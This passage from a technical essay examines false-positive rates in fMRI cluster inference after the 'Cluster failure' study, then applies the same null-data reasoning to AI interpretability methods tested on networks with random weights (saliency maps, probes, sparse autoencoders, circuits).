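To check this, they ran a principal component analysis on the β maps of the 103 people from Oulu, using E2. This analysis finds the pattern that accounts for most of the variation among a set of images. The main pattern included strong variation in the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein running from front to back along the top of the brain. The invented timetables also correlated strongly with the signal in two other large veins, the transverse and sigmoid sinuses.

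Single scans analysed with E4 showed the same problem. Eklund and colleagues published maps for five people from Oulu, and several showed a significant difference between the two invented tasks near the sagittal sinus.

E4 didn't prevent this because randomisation balances a vein's effects only on average. Random timing should make a vein favour one task in some people and the other task in others, but each of the 103 people presumably kept one random timetable throughout, and their 103 values of β at a given vein won't average exactly zero. Every group of 40 comes from those same people, so a chance imbalance near a vein can recur across the 1,000 runs. This fits the researchers' own explanation, "random correlations with artifacts".

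The Oulu scans were probably affected most because of their large voxels (4 × 4 × 4.4 mm), which had twice the volume of the Beijing voxels and 2.6 times that of the Cambridge ones. Larger voxels make a scan more prone to noise from pulse and breathing. MRIQC, an automatic quality-control program, had shown no major differences between the three sites, so a researcher who relied on it would have had no warning that the Oulu scans made a worse null.

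In their 2017 reply to critics, Eklund and colleagues traced the 70% error rate, the most quoted figure in the debate, to one-sample tests of 40 people from Oulu, with a CDT of 0.01, 4 mm of smoothing and FSL's OLS program. They acknowledged that the permutation test had also done poorly on the Oulu scans. Some of that 70% therefore reflects artefacts in the scans rather than a failure of random field theory.

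The same reply gives false positive rates for two-sample tests on the Beijing scans, using 20 people, a CDT of 0.01 and 8 mm of smoothing. The rates were 13 to 20% for SPM, 14 to 18% for FSL's OLS program and 23 to 31% for AFNI, which still had its bug. These are lower than 70%, but resting activity and vein artefacts can't explain them, because those would affect both groups equally.

### Cleaning the scans with ICA FIX

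The project had no recordings of pulse or breathing that would have let the researchers model these artefacts directly. They turned instead to ICA FIX, a cleaning program in FSL. It starts with independent component analysis (ICA), which breaks one person's scan down into a few dozen components:

y(v, t) = Σ m_k(v) · a_k(t) + remainder

Here m_k(v) is the strength of component k at voxel v, and a_k(t) is the component's time course. A vein artefact may form its own component, with a map that traces the vein.

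A classifier trained on hand-labelled components then marks each component as noise or as something to keep. The program removes the noise components from the scan by regression. Eklund and colleagues chose the aggressive option, which removes all the variation the noise components can explain, including any they share with components worth keeping.

They first cleaned all 499 scans with FSL's classifier for standard fMRI data, which was trained on scans with 3.5 mm voxels. They then hand-labelled the components of ten people from each site, 350 to 450 per site, and retrained the classifier separately for each site. The table shows the results of one-sample permutation tests at a CDT of 0.001 and 4 mm of smoothing.

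| Scans | Voxel volume | Error rate without cleaning | What brought it to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 35 mm³ | almost within the 95% interval | supplied classifier |
| Cambridge | 27 mm³ | too high | supplied classifier and a two-sided test |
| Oulu | 70 mm³ | too high | retrained classifier and a two-sided test |

Suppose that, with no true effect, the t-statistic has a lopsided distribution f(x). Flipping signs at random treats 3 and −3 as equally likely, so it replaces f(x) with the average of f(x) and f(−x), and the upper tail comes out wrong. A two-sided test helps because it uses only the size of the statistic. The distribution of the size depends on the sum f(x) + f(−x), which flipping leaves unchanged.

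FSL's parametric OLS test, however, still had error rates above 5% on the same cleaned scans with either classifier. Two-sided tests raised the rates further, as they did in the comparisons of two groups.

Flandin and Friston had treated the permutation test's failure as a sign that the scans were not a true null. By the same reasoning, the test's success on the cleaned scans suggests that no common effect large enough to matter remained. The parametric test still failed on those scans, so the likely cause is its assumptions about the shape and uniformity of the noise.

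This result warrants some caution, because the researchers found the remedy after six others had failed, and anyone who keeps trying may eventually reach 5% by luck. They tested it at only one level of smoothing, since the classifier would need retraining for the others. But the maps offer some independent support. After cleaning, the false clusters were spread more evenly over the brain, and the vein pattern in the Oulu scans had weakened but not disappeared.

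### Nulls by construction and nulls by argument

When a script splits one group of people at random, the null hypothesis of no difference between the halves is true by construction, because they differ only by chance, whatever their brains or blood vessels are doing. The claim that resting scans contain no activation because nobody performed a task depends on an assumption that nothing else in the scans follows the assumed task timetable consistently across people. The Oulu scans show that this assumption can fail without anyone noticing.

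If only an argument supports treating data as null, that assumption needs checking. The dispute over resting scans produced several good checks, such as giving each person a different timetable, mapping where the false positives fall, and running a test with fewer assumptions on the same data. If that test also finds too many effects, the data may not be null.

The t-test's null hypothesis is that the average β is zero, but a neuroscientist wants to know whether the brain responds to the task. A vein artefact can make the average β differ from zero even when the brain doesn't respond. Rejecting the null hypothesis is then correct, but a researcher who publishes the cluster as brain activity is wrong. The Oulu results are therefore good evidence of the risks of a single-group study, but poor evidence against random field theory. Eklund and colleagues expect plenty of published data to be of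 similar quality.

Data may be unrepresentative even when the null is true by construction, as FLAME1's low error rates on resting scans showed. Random splits of task data are the better test here, because the null is true and the data are the kind researchers analyse.

Simulation, by contrast, lets the researcher decide every property of the noise and change one while holding the others fixed. Eklund and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and note that by this standard the Oulu scans should be left out. Real scans have a long-tailed autocorrelation function, uneven smoothness and artefacts all at once. Cleaning reduced the artefacts but left the other two mixed together. Comparing simulated noise that has a long tail and even smoothness with simulated noise that has a Gaussian tail and uneven smoothness could show how much the long tail and the uneven smoothness each contribute to the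 false positives.

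## What the error rates meant for published studies

An error rate of 30% on null data doesn't mean that 30% of published findings are false. The rate applies to studies with no effect anywhere in the brain, and most researchers pick tasks that they expect to activate something. The share of false findings also depends on how often that expectation is right, and on how often the test then detects the effect. If a fraction π of studies have a real effect to find, the test detects it with probability w, and the error rate on null data is α, then the false share among studies that report a cluster is

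(1 − π)α / ((1 − π)α + πw)

The table shows the result for a detection probability of 60%.

| Studies with a real effect | False share at an error rate of 5% | False share at an error rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 33% |
| 10% | 43% | 82% |

An inflated error rate does much more harm in a field that mostly tests unlikely effects than in one that mostly tests strong, expected ones. Nobody knows π for fMRI, so we can't estimate from the null experiments how many published papers are wrong. The formula is also lenient, since it counts a study as correct if any effect in it is real, even when a false cluster appears beside the real one.

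### The 40,000 studies

*Cluster failure* stated that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". That number was an estimate of how many fMRI studies existed in total. *Wired* reported that a software bug had called 15 years of research into question, and Motherboard reported that tens of thousands of studies might be flawed. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, took the problem seriously but objected to the headlines. The bug affected only AFNI, and most brain research doesn't use fMRI. The wider problem with cluster tests affected maps of task activation, but probably not studies of the connections between regions.

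Nichols came to regret the number and asked the journal, PNAS, for a correction. In his NISOx blog post *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols writes that PNAS at first declined because the change corrected an interpretation and not a fact, but agreed in July 2016. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to "weakly significant" results. In a second corrected sentence, the researchers write that poor archiving and data sharing make it unlikely that anyone can redo the problematic analyses.

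Nichols also estimated how many papers had used the worst setting. He took the number of papers found in a PubMed search and multiplied it by proportions from two surveys, one by Carp of papers from 2007 to 2012 and the other by Woo and colleagues.

| Papers | Share of the row above | Source of the share | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention fMRI in title or abstract | | 42,158 search results, rounded down | 40,000 |
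| Contain original data | 0.80 | Carp, 241 of 300 papers | 32,000 |
| Correct for multiple tests | 0.59 | Carp | 18,880 |
| Use cluster inference | 0.79 | Woo and colleagues | 14,915 |
| Use a CDT of 0.01 or looser | 0.24 | Woo and colleagues, 115 of 480 papers | 3,579 |

The result is about 3,500 papers, which is 9% of the literature or 11% of the papers with original data. Nichols called it a rough exercise based on "perhaps fragile samples". Sampling error in the last share alone gives a range of about 3,000 to 4,150. Woo and colleagues also surveyed only leading journals, and habits elsewhere may differ. A few of the 3,500 papers may have used permutation tests, which would make their p-values more trustworthy. But the count leaves out papers with a CDT of 0.005, which made up 82 of the 480. The same multiplication gives another 2,500 of these papers, and their error rates presumably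 lie between those at 0.01 and 0.001.

By the same method, about 13,100 papers with original data made no correction for multiple tests. Nichols had expected more affected cluster studies, and had not realised how many papers skipped correction. Some of the uncorrected studies will have looked only at a small region chosen in advance, but very few perform just one test. The uncorrected papers are the larger problem, though the headlines were about faulty software. There are almost four times as many of them as papers with the loose CDT, and their error rates are probably worse, since the ten-voxel rule gave false positives in at least half of null analyses with nearly every program.

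In a January 2018 review, Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI papers had used a CDT of 0.01 with a parametric test. That was a thousand fewer than the earlier estimate, which was based on a larger literature, but the share was still about 11%.

The correction came after the press coverage. In April 2017, PNAS published *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, a commentary in which Brown and Behrmann wrote that the overstatements and the press coverage had cast doubt on fMRI and possibly damaged cognitive neuroscience. They accepted that permutation tests could improve some analyses, but not that these tests could solve every problem. They wanted physicists, statisticians and neuroscientists to model the noise from what is known about blood flow, anatomy and the scanner, and to report effect sizes and confidence intervals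 instead of relying on p-values. This is a reasonable long-term aim, but a more detailed noise model would also need testing on real null data, because the old model had looked reasonable too.

### The same task data, two sets of p-values

In their 2015 preprint, Eklund and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on four public data sets from people performing real tasks, which gives readers of old papers some idea of how much the p-values would change under a valid test. The tasks included judging rhymes, deciding whether to accept gambles, and classifying words as living or nonliving things. The researchers analysed each data set with FSL's OLS program and its permutation program, randomise, and kept everything else the same.

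At a CDT of 0.01, the permutation p-value for a cluster of about 400 voxels was roughly 10 to 100 times the parametric one. In the data set on words and objects, one cluster had a p-value of 0.018 by the parametric test and 0.249 by the permutation test, which means noise alone would produce a cluster at least that large in about a quarter of such studies. At a CDT of 0.001, the permutation p-value for a cluster of 100 voxels was 1.25 to 10 times the parametric one.

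If the p-value grows tenfold under permutation, a parametric result has to reach 0.005 to stay significant at 5%, and if it grows a hundredfold, 0.0005. Many published clusters would not meet these thresholds. The comparison also partly answers the objection to resting-state scans, because the gap between the tests appeared in ordinary task data. But the tests looked for activity in a single group, where permutation had also sometimes given too many false positives, so the true p-values may be even higher.

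Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2016), in *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?*, used the same task data to look for a practical cutoff. They argued that the false discovery rate matters more to researchers than the FWER, and controlled it as follows:

1. Flip the signs of randomly chosen people's maps 5,000 times, and record the sizes of all the clusters each time.
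2. Pool these sizes, giving each of the 5,000 rounds equal weight.
3. Give each real cluster an uncorrected p-value, based on how often the pooled clusters are at least as large.
4. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one for which p(i) ≤ 0.05 · i/m. Accept that cluster and every cluster with a smaller p-value.

At a CDT of 0.001, only one cluster that was significant under random field theory failed this test. At 0.01, clusters passed reliably only if their parametric corrected p-value was 0.00001 or lower, which is 5,000 times stricter than the usual 0.05. In a 2017 PNAS letter on this work, Kessler and colleagues called the result promising for the 8,500 or more papers they estimated had used a CDT of 0.001.

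A cluster passes the rule in step 4 more easily when other clusters in the table have small p-values. Among 20 clusters, the smallest p-value must be 0.0025 or lower to pass alone, while 0.025 is enough for a cluster that ranks tenth. A weak cluster can therefore pass in a study with many real effects and fail in a study with few, so the good result at 0.001 may not carry over to studies of subtle effects. In their 2017 reply, Eklund and colleagues welcomed the analysis but warned that the cutoff of 0.00001 probably depends on the software, the type of scan, the smoothing and the number of people. They thought an old result could be settled only by reanalysing its data or applying a new threshold to its full statistical map.

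### Four kinds of significant cluster

Most old studies have shared neither, so readers have to judge them without a reanalysis. Eklund and colleagues suggest thinking of four possibilities for a cluster from an affected study:

| Name | Real effect in the population studied? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robust true positive | Yes | Stays significant with better methods |
| Fragile true positive | Yes | Loses significance with better methods |
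| False positive | No | The cluster was noise |
| Idiosyncratic false positive | No | The cluster was noise, but later studies find the effect in other populations |

Even a full reanalysis often can't determine whether a reported cluster is a real effect or noise. The cluster whose p-value rose to 0.249 might be noise, or it might be a real effect that the study had too few people to detect reliably. A new study helps more, but it can mislead if it samples a different population. Suppose a study of teenagers reports a cluster that is noise, and a later study finds a real effect at the same spot in older adults. The second result would seem to confirm the first, even though the claim about teenagers was wrong.

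Eklund and colleagues recommend the most scepticism towards uncorrected findings, and great scepticism towards clusters at a CDT of 0.01 that only just pass the 5% level. Large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 might survive. Nichols makes a similar distinction on the NISOx blog and adds that meta-analysis can combine many doubtful studies to see which effects hold up. To support this, Nichols wants researchers to publish the statistic at every voxel, as geneticists do for every gene, instead of pictures of the significant areas.

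### Thresholds after 2016

Two journals issued guidelines on thresholds in 2016. One asked for a cluster-defining threshold such as 0.001 unless the researchers used a permutation test. The other suggested that researchers who don't aim to locate an effect precisely might accept a more liberal threshold and test fewer regions, because studies with fewer than 50 people per group usually have limited power.

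Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, checked 388 task fMRI papers from 2017. Of these, 95.6% corrected for multiple tests, compared with 59% in Carp's survey. Cluster inference remained the usual method, used in 270 papers. Among those 270, 128 used a CDT of 0.001 or stricter, and 72 used 0.01 or looser. The looser group made up 29% of the papers that stated a CDT (21 did not), slightly more than the 24% in Nichols's calculation. Thresholds still varied by software, with 71% of SPM studies meeting the stricter standard but only 38% of AFNI studies and 23% of FSL studies.

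Yeung concluded that practice had hardly changed since the early 2010s. That seems right for the CDT but too pessimistic about correction in general. The survey also came too early to measure the effect of *Cluster failure*. Yeung ran the search in July 2017, about a year after that paper appeared, so many of the surveyed researchers must have chosen their thresholds before they could have read it.

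Only six of the 270 cluster studies used permutation. Lack of software was no longer a good excuse, because AFNI now included a permutation program, as FSL already did, and SPM users could install an add-on called SnPM. Permutation can also handle more than simple group comparisons. Eklund and colleagues point out that it works for almost any regression model with independent errors.

Later methods use permutation to find how much of a significant cluster is active, which the ordinary cluster test doesn't show. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis* (Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues, 2020) computes a lower bound on this proportion. It uses permutations to find a rising series of p-value limits, l₁, l₂ and so on. With 95% confidence, for every u at once, fewer than u inactive voxels in the whole brain have p-values below l_u. In one example, a cluster has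 1,000 voxels, and the best bound comes from u = 97. The cluster has 328 voxels with p-values below that limit. At most 96 of these can be inactive, so at least 232, or 23% of the cluster, are active. The bound holds for any cluster the researcher chooses, even after looking at the results. Andreella and colleagues checked the method on the resting-state scans from *Cluster failure*, which had by then become a test set for new statistics.

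### The cost in missed effects

A stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2020), in *Cluster failure or power failure?*, called the focus on false positives important but incomplete, because a good test should also detect real effects. The resting-state experiment measured only false positives, so a test that never reported an effect would have scored perfectly.

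Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022), in *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, used scans of about 1,000 people performing seven tasks to measure directly how well different methods detect differences between task and rest in the connections between brain regions. They treated the full-sample result as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples of 40, 80 or 120 people and counted how many of the true differences each method found. In this study, a cluster is a group of linked connections, not a patch of brain.

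With 40 people, cluster inference had an 80% chance of detecting the effect for at most a quarter of the connections. Even with 120 people, it reached that level for fewer than half. Controlling the false discovery rate instead of the FWER helped about as much as doubling the sample. With 40 people and an effect of half a standard deviation, tests of single connections found 3% of the effects with FWER control and 80% with false discovery rate control. Tests of whole networks also found more, but about 30% of the connections in the networks they detected showed no matching effect.

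False positives made up less than 1% of all detections in this study, largely because the researchers assumed that every connection had some true effect, so a detection on task data was false only if it had the wrong sign. When they instead set small effects to zero, false positives covered up to 3.1% of all connections. The results for connections also may not hold for task activation. Still, they are good evidence that a typical study of a few dozen people misses many true effects, and many of the clusters that disappear under a valid test could be fragile true positives. Researchers who can't collect more data are better off accepting a stated proportion of false discoveries than using a loose CDT with an unknown error rate.

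Recent tools make measuring statistical power routine. *PRISME*, a toolbox from January 2026, estimates the power of tests on single voxels or connections, clusters, networks and the whole brain. *Measurement prediction and power analysis for fNIRS and DOT*, a July 2026 paper on imaging the brain with light, simulated 1,000 studies for each combination of sample size and number of task blocks. It used a cluster test with 1,024 permutations and counted how many studies found anything.

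### Random splits in other imaging fields

Greve and Fischl's 2018 study of the cortex had already shown that anatomical measurements could produce the same kind of error. White, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity*, applied the design of *Cluster failure* to mice. Their camera records changes in blood across the surface of the brain, and the analysis maps how strongly each pixel's signal follows the signal at a chosen point. They noted that researchers often demonstrate a statistical method by showing that it highlights a response they already expect, which leaves the method's false-positive rate unknown.

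White and colleagues scanned 26 normal mice and repeatedly split them into two equal groups. They tried every possible split of a 16-mouse subset and 10,000 splits of all 26. Random field theory for Gaussian images gave false positives in 15% of cluster analyses and 62% of pixelwise analyses. Using the formulas for t-statistics instead could bring both rates down to 5%, and permutation tests controlled the error rate throughout.

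The pattern is the reverse of that in fMRI, where voxelwise tests had been safe and cluster tests had failed, probably because there were so few animals. With 16 mice, a t-statistic above 4 is about 20 times as common under the null as a Gaussian z-score above 4, and a pixelwise test depends entirely on such extreme values. SPM and FSL avoid treating t-statistics as z-scores by converting them first. A researcher who followed the advice from fMRI and switched to pixelwise inference would have made the error rate worse.

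The researchers also found a bug in the open-source package they had started from, which other groups had already used in published work. The package calculated the minimum cluster size for a threshold of p = 0.001 but formed the clusters at p = 0.05, the default in the programming language, so clusters of noise could easily exceed the minimum size.

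## Interpretability methods run on networks with random weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using a table of weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A method for finding learned concepts or algorithms should therefore find none in a network with random weights. Making such a network takes little compute, so interpretability researchers can easily use one as their equivalent of the resting-state scan.

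Used as null data, a network with random weights has the same weakness as the Oulu scans, because it can contain real structure even though it has learned nothing. A sentence has structure before any network processes it, and random layers pass much of that structure on. A positive result can therefore reflect structure in the input, even though it would be wrong to attribute that structure to learning.

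### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it influences the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, gives the example of the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). In this example the explanation is the weights themselves, so changing the weights must change the explanation.

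Adebayo and colleagues checked whether this holds for real image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, cumulatively from the output layer backwards or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists their similarity measures, including the rank correlation between pixels, and names two methods that failed because their maps hardly depended on the weights, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

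Both methods alter the gradient during backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradient unaltered does respond to random weights. For integrated gradients, one of these methods, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

A map that barely changes when the network's weights are randomised may still describe the image accurately. An edge detector, for example, can draw a recognisable outline of a bird without using a network. It is a mistake to present that outline as the reason the network answered "bird".

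*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later disputed the test itself, showing that the outcome depends on the images. In an image with one prominent object, a trained and a random network may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation now passed the test, as the plain gradient did, because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

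Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports low similarity after randomisation as evidence for its own maps. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it describes their role correctly. The test also gives no error rate, because it compares two maps and has no threshold above which a map counts as a finding.

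### Probes on random encoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe predicts well, they conclude that the network represents the property.

Conneau and colleagues in 2018, and Hewitt and Manning in 2019, found that probes could also recover linguistic information from random encoders, which are untrained networks that turn sentences into lists of numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights.

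Layers with random weights can preserve information about the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely gives different inputs different activations when its weights are random. The proof ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. The words "awful" and "delightful" therefore produce different activations, and a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which activations go with which label.

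The probe correctly detects that the information is present. The result becomes a false alarm when a researcher concludes from it that the network learned to represent sentiment or uses it. A useful measure is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random one. Later researchers also limited the probe's capacity or tested it on control tasks with meaningless labels.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

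A single activation in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ Σ z_j · d_j

where each d_j is a direction and most of the strengths z_j are zero for any given input. Each j is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

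An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models. They give a model passages in which a latent is active, and the model writes a description of the latent. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model. An embedding is the list of numbers a model looks up for each token (a word or piece of a word).

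| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Fully re-randomised | random | random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | as before training | as before training |
| Control | new random numbers each time a token occurs | trained |

The researchers trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text. Each had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, with 32 latents active at a time. The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

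In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively poorly in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed with model size. On standard measures of how well the SAE reproduces the activations, the random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control.

A possible reason is that some latents follow a single token, which makes them easy to describe and lets the description predict well when they are active. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent was active on the token "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis lessons, patient simulators or shoes. In a re-randomised version, another was active on "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov.

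These high scores therefore mostly reflect real properties of the input. The control supports this reading, because the scores collapse when it removes any consistent link between a token and its embedding, so the scoring procedure doesn't give a high score to just any latent. But a high score doesn't establish that the network has learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the models. If p_i is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy

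H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

is zero for a latent tied to one token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer. It generally stayed lower in the random versions, where the latents with high entropy also tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained models had latents that were spread over many tokens and still easy to describe. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstraction.

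The researchers offer two explanations for the structure in random networks. The input may already be in superposition, and random layers may preserve it. If x = Dz plus noise, with most of z equal to zero, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z plus noise, which is again a sparse combination of directions. Alternatively, random layers may create the structure. When the researchers passed pure Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was nearly as easy to encode sparsely as the output from inputs built to be sparse. In that case, an SAE could find structure that comes from neither training nor language. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

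Heap and colleagues also stress that SAEs may well capture learned computation in trained models, and that their own tests covered only one model family and one text collection. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that the scores did separate trained from random transformers with a single layer. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted far more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare, whereas most words are rare.

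### Better discriminators in 2026

Several studies in 2026 used random networks to look for measures that better distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs from several random seeds on GPT-2 and on a version of it with random weights. Descriptions of the random model's latents again scored highly, but the latents did not reappear from one seed to the next. A latent that does reappear can still follow a single token, so reproducibility isn't a complete safeguard.

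*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measured how unevenly the directions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents are arranged, using a ratio whose minimum is 1. In a copy of the small language model SmolLM2-135M with random weights, the ratio was between 1.0038 and 1.0065. The trained model's ratio was above this range in all ten layers tested. The SAEs were fitted the same way for both models, so fitting alone doesn't produce the trained model's unevenness, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

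*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) comes closer to measuring an error rate, because it applies a fixed threshold and counts how many results pass. Its method looks for concepts in small groups of raw activations, without using an SAE.

| Model | Average score, random | Average score, trained | Candidates above threshold, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
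| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The study attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similar embeddings passing through the random layers. Under the familywise standard used in brain imaging, the whole search on Mistral counts as one false positive, so one search in three failed, even though Mistral's 11 candidates are only 6% of the total, close to a nominal 5%. With one random copy per model, there are far too few runs to estimate a rate.

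Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths z_j, and a decoder, which holds the directions d_j. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The table combines results from two SAE designs and several sparsity settings, with dashes where the paper gives no comparable average.

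| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on the standard measures. The soft-frozen baseline does, but it is a weak null because its decoder can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines are a fairer test, and they do clearly worse on explained variance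 and editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for auto-interpretability.

The exception is prediction from a single latent, where a frozen decoder did as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. This SAE had 73,728 latents, about as many as a brain scan has voxels, and the test picks the best one. But the language model and the encoder were both trained, so the chosen latent may also reflect something the model learned. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of the measures, "not a verdict against SAEs".

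### Many explanations for one small network

Researchers using circuit methods look for a small part of a network that produces a given behaviour by itself, then work out what each of its components computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this procedure has a unique answer. They used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility, and trained them on logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.

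One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. A search in the opposite direction, which started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, found 159 perfect matches. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one.

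Some of these explanations differ only in their labels. For an example network, the appendix lists both ¬(A∧B) ∧ (A∨B) and ¬((A∧B) ∨ ¬(A∨B)) as valid algorithms. The two are logically equivalent, and they use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 exchanged. Other explanations place the same step in different neurons, so they describe different mechanisms.

Nearly all these networks were trained. The only evidence on random ones is a sentence in the appendix, which reports that random networks that happen to implement a gate also have several explanations. Such a network does compute the gate, so finding a circuit in it isn't a false positive. The study is good evidence that a perfect score doesn't identify a unique mechanism, but it provides little information about how often circuit methods find mechanisms that don't exist.

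Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, and that several explanations may be acceptable if each one helps predict or control the network. They found fewer interpretations when a network was trained on several gates at once. But the last layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

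*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC, a standard algorithm for finding circuits in language models, returned substantially different circuits when the only change was the order in which it visited components within a layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared 75 circuits from trained models with random parts of the same models. Every circuit outperformed all 100 random parts with the same number of connections, and removing any one of the circuits reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

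This baseline rules out the possibility that any part of the network of that size would perform as well. It is more lenient than a permutation test for brain scans, which searches each shuffled data set and keeps the largest cluster. The baseline instead compares a circuit found by a search with 100 randomly chosen ones. A search that optimises performance should beat random choices even if the circuit it finds isn't the mechanism the network normally uses.

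### Causal abstraction with flexible maps

Causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm and tests whether a network implements it. For example, the sentence "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". An algorithm could find this answer by storing one intermediate value, whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then outputting the other name. If the network works this way, replacing that value with the one from a sentence where the person named first is the giver should change the answer to "Ben".

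The researcher doesn't know where the network stores the value, so a method called distributed alignment search looks for it with an alignment map φ:

1. Run the network on two inputs and record the activations of one layer.
2. Apply φ to both sets of activations.
3. Copy a fixed group of coordinates from the second set into the first.
4. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish its computation.
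5. Adjust φ, but not the network, until the answers match those of the algorithm.

The score is how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts after such a swap on new examples. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activations. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without this restriction.

They prove that for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some map matches the two perfectly. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and every input must produce distinct activations in every layer. Every possible output must be reachable from each layer, the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task.

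In the proof, the map φ does the whole computation, in effect by containing a lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations, so φ can write the input's identity into every coordinate. After a swap, the mixed coordinates identify both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. This mixture never occurs in normal operation, so the inverse map can send it to any activations that make the network give that answer.

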